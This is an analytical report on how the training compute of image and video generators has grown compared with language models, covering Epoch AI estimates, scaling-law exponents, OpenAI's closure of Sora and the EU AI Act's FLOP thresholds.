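ByteDance wanted a cheaper way to train and chose a model that could run on a single chip, so Seaweed-7B is weak evidence about the largest training runs of 2025. It does show that a capable video model no longer had to match Movie Gen's compute. A regression on all video models could therefore show much slower growth than the record for the largest training run does.

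The threshold judgements cannot replace the missing compute estimates for the largest models. As an illustration, if Veo 2 took exactly the threshold amount of 10²⁵ FLOP, training compute would have grown 3.9x per year between DALL-E and Veo 2's release in December 2024. Because the rate also depends on the date, assigning the same figure to Sora, which OpenAI announced in February 2024, raises it to 5.6x, and assigning it to Veo 3, from May 2025, lowers it to 3.4x.

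Epoch AI's range for Sora Turbo is more informative because it has an upper limit as well as a lower one. It implies that training compute grew by 2.2x to 7.0x per year from DALL-E to Sora Turbo's release in December 2024.

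## Comparison with language models

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x per year since 2020. The highest disclosed training compute for image and video generators grew 2.6x per year from DALL-E to Movie Gen Video. In October 2024, it was about a thirtieth of the record for language models, though undisclosed models could account for much of that gap. Unless a source is named, the rates and ratios below are new calculations from Epoch AI's figures.

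### Growth at the language frontier

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x per year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold. Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

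Growth may have slowed since then. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures from October 2026 that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ calculations. That is at most twice Grok 4's total, whereas growth of 5x a year over the 15 months between them would have produced about 4 × 10²⁷. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. One reason for the slowdown may be that developers now use a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports.

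Epoch AI gives two growth rates for the training compute of notable models of all kinds since 2010. The headline rate is 4.4x per year, while the regression table on the same page lists 4.7x, with a 90% interval from 4.3x to 5.2x. Epoch AI does not explain the difference. Both rates fall within the interval, but compounded over 15 years they give totals that differ by a factor of 2.7.

### Measuring both in the same way

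The 5x per year rate for language models isn't directly comparable with the 6.6x per year from NÜWA to Movie Gen Video. Epoch AI fits the language trend to many models, so an error in one of them has little effect, whereas the video rate depends on only two. Growth rates calculated from two language models also vary widely. The rate from Google's PaLM to Grok 4 is 5.1x per year, but from PaLM to DeepSeek-V3, a later model that a Chinese company trained cheaply, it is only 1.1x.

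A fairer comparison takes the largest disclosed model of each kind on the same two dates:

| Date | Language record (FLOP) | Image and video record (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2021 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ | DALL-E, 4.7 × 10²² | 6.6 |
| 4 October 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Movie Gen Video, 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 31 |
| Growth per year | 3.9x | 2.6x | |

The language rate is below 5x because this method follows only the largest model. If the first and last compute figures were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the true rate could be from 2.2x to 7.0x for language and from 1.4x to 4.6x for images and video. Those ranges overlap, so training compute could have grown equally fast for both kinds of model. The higher estimate for Movie Gen Video, 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would raise the image and video rate to 3.1x.

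### Models from the same company

Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences in budget and hardware:

| Company | Image or video model | Language model | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DALL-E, January 2021 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 6.6 |
| Google | Parti, June 2022 | PaLM, April 2022 | 4.9 |
| Meta | Movie Gen Video, October 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 24 |

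In each pair, the company used several times as much compute for the language model. The pairs do not show that the gap has widened, because each comes from a different company and the Meta ratio ranges from 12 to 32 depending on the estimate for Movie Gen Video.

Other pairs give quite different ratios. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, from April 2022, used slightly more compute than InstructGPT, the company's largest language model in Epoch AI's table at the time. Meta's image generator Make-A-Scene, from March 2022, used about a fifth of the compute of Meta's largest language model at that point. Less than six weeks later, Meta released OPT-175B, which used 67 times as much compute as Make-A-Scene. With OPT-175B as the starting point, the gap between Meta's language models and its image and video models narrowed between 2022 and 2024.

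Movie Gen Video came 3.1 years after the first language model in the table with more training compute, Google's FLAN 137B, from September 2021. The FLAN figure is doubtful, since Epoch AI lists less than a fifth as much compute for LaMDA, a Google model of the same size and family. Without FLAN, the first language model with more compute is PaLM, and the delay is 2.5 years. If Movie Gen Video took 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the first is GPT-4, and the delay is 1.6 years.

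The delay was much shorter within Meta. Its first language model trained with more compute than Movie Gen was Llama 3-70B, released less than six months before Movie Gen. Much of the delay relative to the whole field therefore reflects Meta's late start on very large models of any kind.

### Is video catching up?

Language models also went through a period of catching up. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models had grown 9.5x per year since June 2017 (90% interval: 7.4x to 12.2x), about twice the rate for notable models overall. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to about 5.0x per year around mid-2020.

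Epoch AI tentatively suggests that language models started with far less training compute than the largest AI systems, and that their compute growth slowed once they caught up. Compute in OpenAI's GPT series followed this pattern, growing more than a hundredfold per year from GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-3 in May 2020, then 4.5x per year to GPT-4 in March 2023. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had the largest training run before 2020, and GPT-3 used nearly three times as much compute.

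The gap in training compute between video models and language models has narrowed. When NÜWA came out in November 2021, the largest language model had used between 120 and 280 times as much compute as NÜWA, depending on whether FLAN 137B counts. By Movie Gen's release, the ratio had fallen to 31. Part of that change came from video models catching up with image generators, though, and the largest image or video model fell further behind the largest language model over nearly the same period.

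Video models would take about 12 years to close the 31-fold gap with language models if their training compute kept growing at 6.6x per year and that of language models at 5x. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $800 million, compared with less than $200,000 for one the size of AlphaStar's.

If Epoch AI is right that Veo 2 used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, then Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest language model when Veo 2 was released, had used at most five times as much. Video models would then have closed most of the gap with language models by December 2024. Grok 3, trained with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, widened it again two months later.

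### Do generators gain less from more compute?

One possible reason for smaller training runs is that extra compute improves a generator less than it improves a language model. Researchers study this with scaling laws, which relate compute to loss, a measure of prediction error. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the same kind of curve to images, video and other data:

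loss = floor + (*C*₀ / *C*)^α

Here *C* is training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. No amount of compute removes the floor, and a larger exponent α means that the rest of the loss shrinks faster. Newer studies of diffusion models give similar exponents:

| Study | Data | Exponent | Fall in loss above the floor for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Images | 0.10–0.19 | 21–35% |
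| Henighan and colleagues | Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* | Driving video | 0.154 | 30% |
| Ge and colleagues | Images | 0.16 | 31% |
| Ge and colleagues | Video | 0.18 | 34% |

*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports its exponent directly. The exponents for Ge and colleagues follow from their separate fits for model size and data.

For language, Henighan and colleagues give an exponent of 0.048, which means that ten times the compute cuts loss by 10%. They could not estimate a floor for language, so the 10% applies to the whole loss, while the larger figure for video applies only to the loss above the floor. At 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the floor already makes up about four fifths of the video loss, and ten times as much compute cuts the whole loss by about 5%.

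Further training may still be useful after the loss curve flattens, because the last small improvements may matter most. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify images, larger models still did better even where the generative loss had levelled off.

Lower loss also does not always mean better performance. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters to generate videos of a small Rubik's Cube. Each model was given three faces of a solved cube and a list of nine turns, so it had to keep track of hidden stickers. After 1.5 million training videos, the largest model had a lower loss than one with 70 million parameters, but it got all the visible stickers right in only 4% of the frames checked, compared with 41% for the smaller model. With more training, the largest model reached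 84%, using about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model with 2.8 million parameters on the sticker colours instead of video. It was more than 99% accurate after 20 turns and used nearly 8,000 times less compute. A small video model trained to predict both the stickers and the pixels matched a much larger video-only model that had used 30 times as much compute. Video models may therefore need a lot of compute to learn what happens in a scene, but changing the training task can sometimes greatly reduce the amount they need.

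The benefits of more training compute are better documented for language models, where Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of a decade's improvement to larger scale. The evidence does not show that image and video generators stop improving at the scale of the largest runs. The image models of Chickering and colleagues scaled as predictably as language models up to 10²² FLOP. The video experiments by Ge and colleagues stop at 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Movie Gen Video was trained with about 1,700 times as much.

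### Budgets and the end of Sora

Financial return is a more convincing explanation. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5x per year, and companies can sustain that growth only if they expect a large return. OpenAI, at least, has so far struggled to earn one from video.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app was due to close on 26 April and the service for developers on 24 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing resources, and Sora was using a significant amount of compute while all the leading AI companies were short of it. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would move the resources to more profitable uses. OpenAI also decided against offering video generation in ChatGPT, according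 to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

Training was probably a small part of Sora's cost. *Why Sora failed*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that generating videos for users cost about $15 million per day. The estimate is rough, but at that rate a day of video generation cost almost as much as a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, which costs $16 million.

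Chickering and colleagues' ratio of 200 tokens per parameter implies that an image generator with the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B should have about 180 billion parameters, six times as many as Movie Gen Video. A diffusion model runs its network dozens of times for each picture, so a generator that large would be expensive to run, which gives developers a reason to keep generators small.

A small model can still have a large training run, however. Chickering and colleagues found that a smaller image model trained on twice the ideal amount of data per parameter had a loss less than 0.5% above the best possible for the same compute. In one set of language models, the gap was about 4%. A company could therefore keep its generator fairly cheap to run and still spend more on training it.

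The decision on Sora came well after the gap in the public figures appeared, so it cannot explain that gap, though it may affect later ones. OpenAI is continuing some video research. A spokesperson told Information Age that its Sora team is still working on simulating the physical world for robotics. If that team trains larger models without releasing them, outsiders may never learn how much compute the training used.

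### Cheaper training and missing figures

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ge and colleagues' Chimera reached the same training loss as a comparable version of Alibaba's Wan 2.1 with 7.3 times less compute. Training Chimera took about 600 H100-days, while Alibaba reports about 12,400 for its image generator Z-Image-Turbo. Assuming 35% utilization, these equal 1.8 × 10²² and 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, both below Parti's figure. Despite using less compute, Chimera scores competitively with Z-Image-Turbo on two automatic tests of how well images match their prompts.

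Language models have also become more efficient, so efficiency alone explains the gap poorly. Several of Chimera's main components come from language models. Language model developers used their efficiency gains to train better models and kept increasing compute. Video model developers could do the same if they had the money and expected enough benefit.

Missing figures could make the gap look much larger than it is. If Sora used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, then GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, used at most 2.2 times as much. This ratio is smaller than in any of the three same-company pairs. Models such as GPT-4o also generate images, but all of their compute is counted as language compute, which adds to the problem. Some large language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, lack estimates too, so the language record may also be too low.

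Smaller budgets and missing figures are therefore the most plausible explanations, but the public data cannot show how much each contributes.

### What this means for rules set in FLOP

The European Commission's 10²³ FLOP guideline for general-purpose models covers image and video generators as well as language models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it sets no separate threshold for image or video generators. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

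The lower threshold covers some generators but misses others with similar abilities. DALL·E 2, Parti, Movie Gen Video and Seaweed-7B are above it, and so is Z-Image-Turbo by this report's estimate. Chimera is well below it. Counting rules could matter for models near the threshold. For example, including text encoders could bring Stable Diffusion 3 to 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. Many more models may exceed the threshold than public lists suggest. Epoch AI says the number of published models above 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projections, which cover only notable models.

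No image or video generator with a numerical estimate in Epoch AI's table exceeds the higher threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it believes exceed it, of which 30 are language models, many of them also able to interpret images. The other three are Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, and the evidence for them is weak. Regulators could settle these cases by asking the developers, who know how much compute they used.

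Similar image generators can also fall on different sides of the higher threshold. GPT-4o, whose total training compute includes its language training, is well above it. A separate image generator could produce equally good pictures and remain below it.
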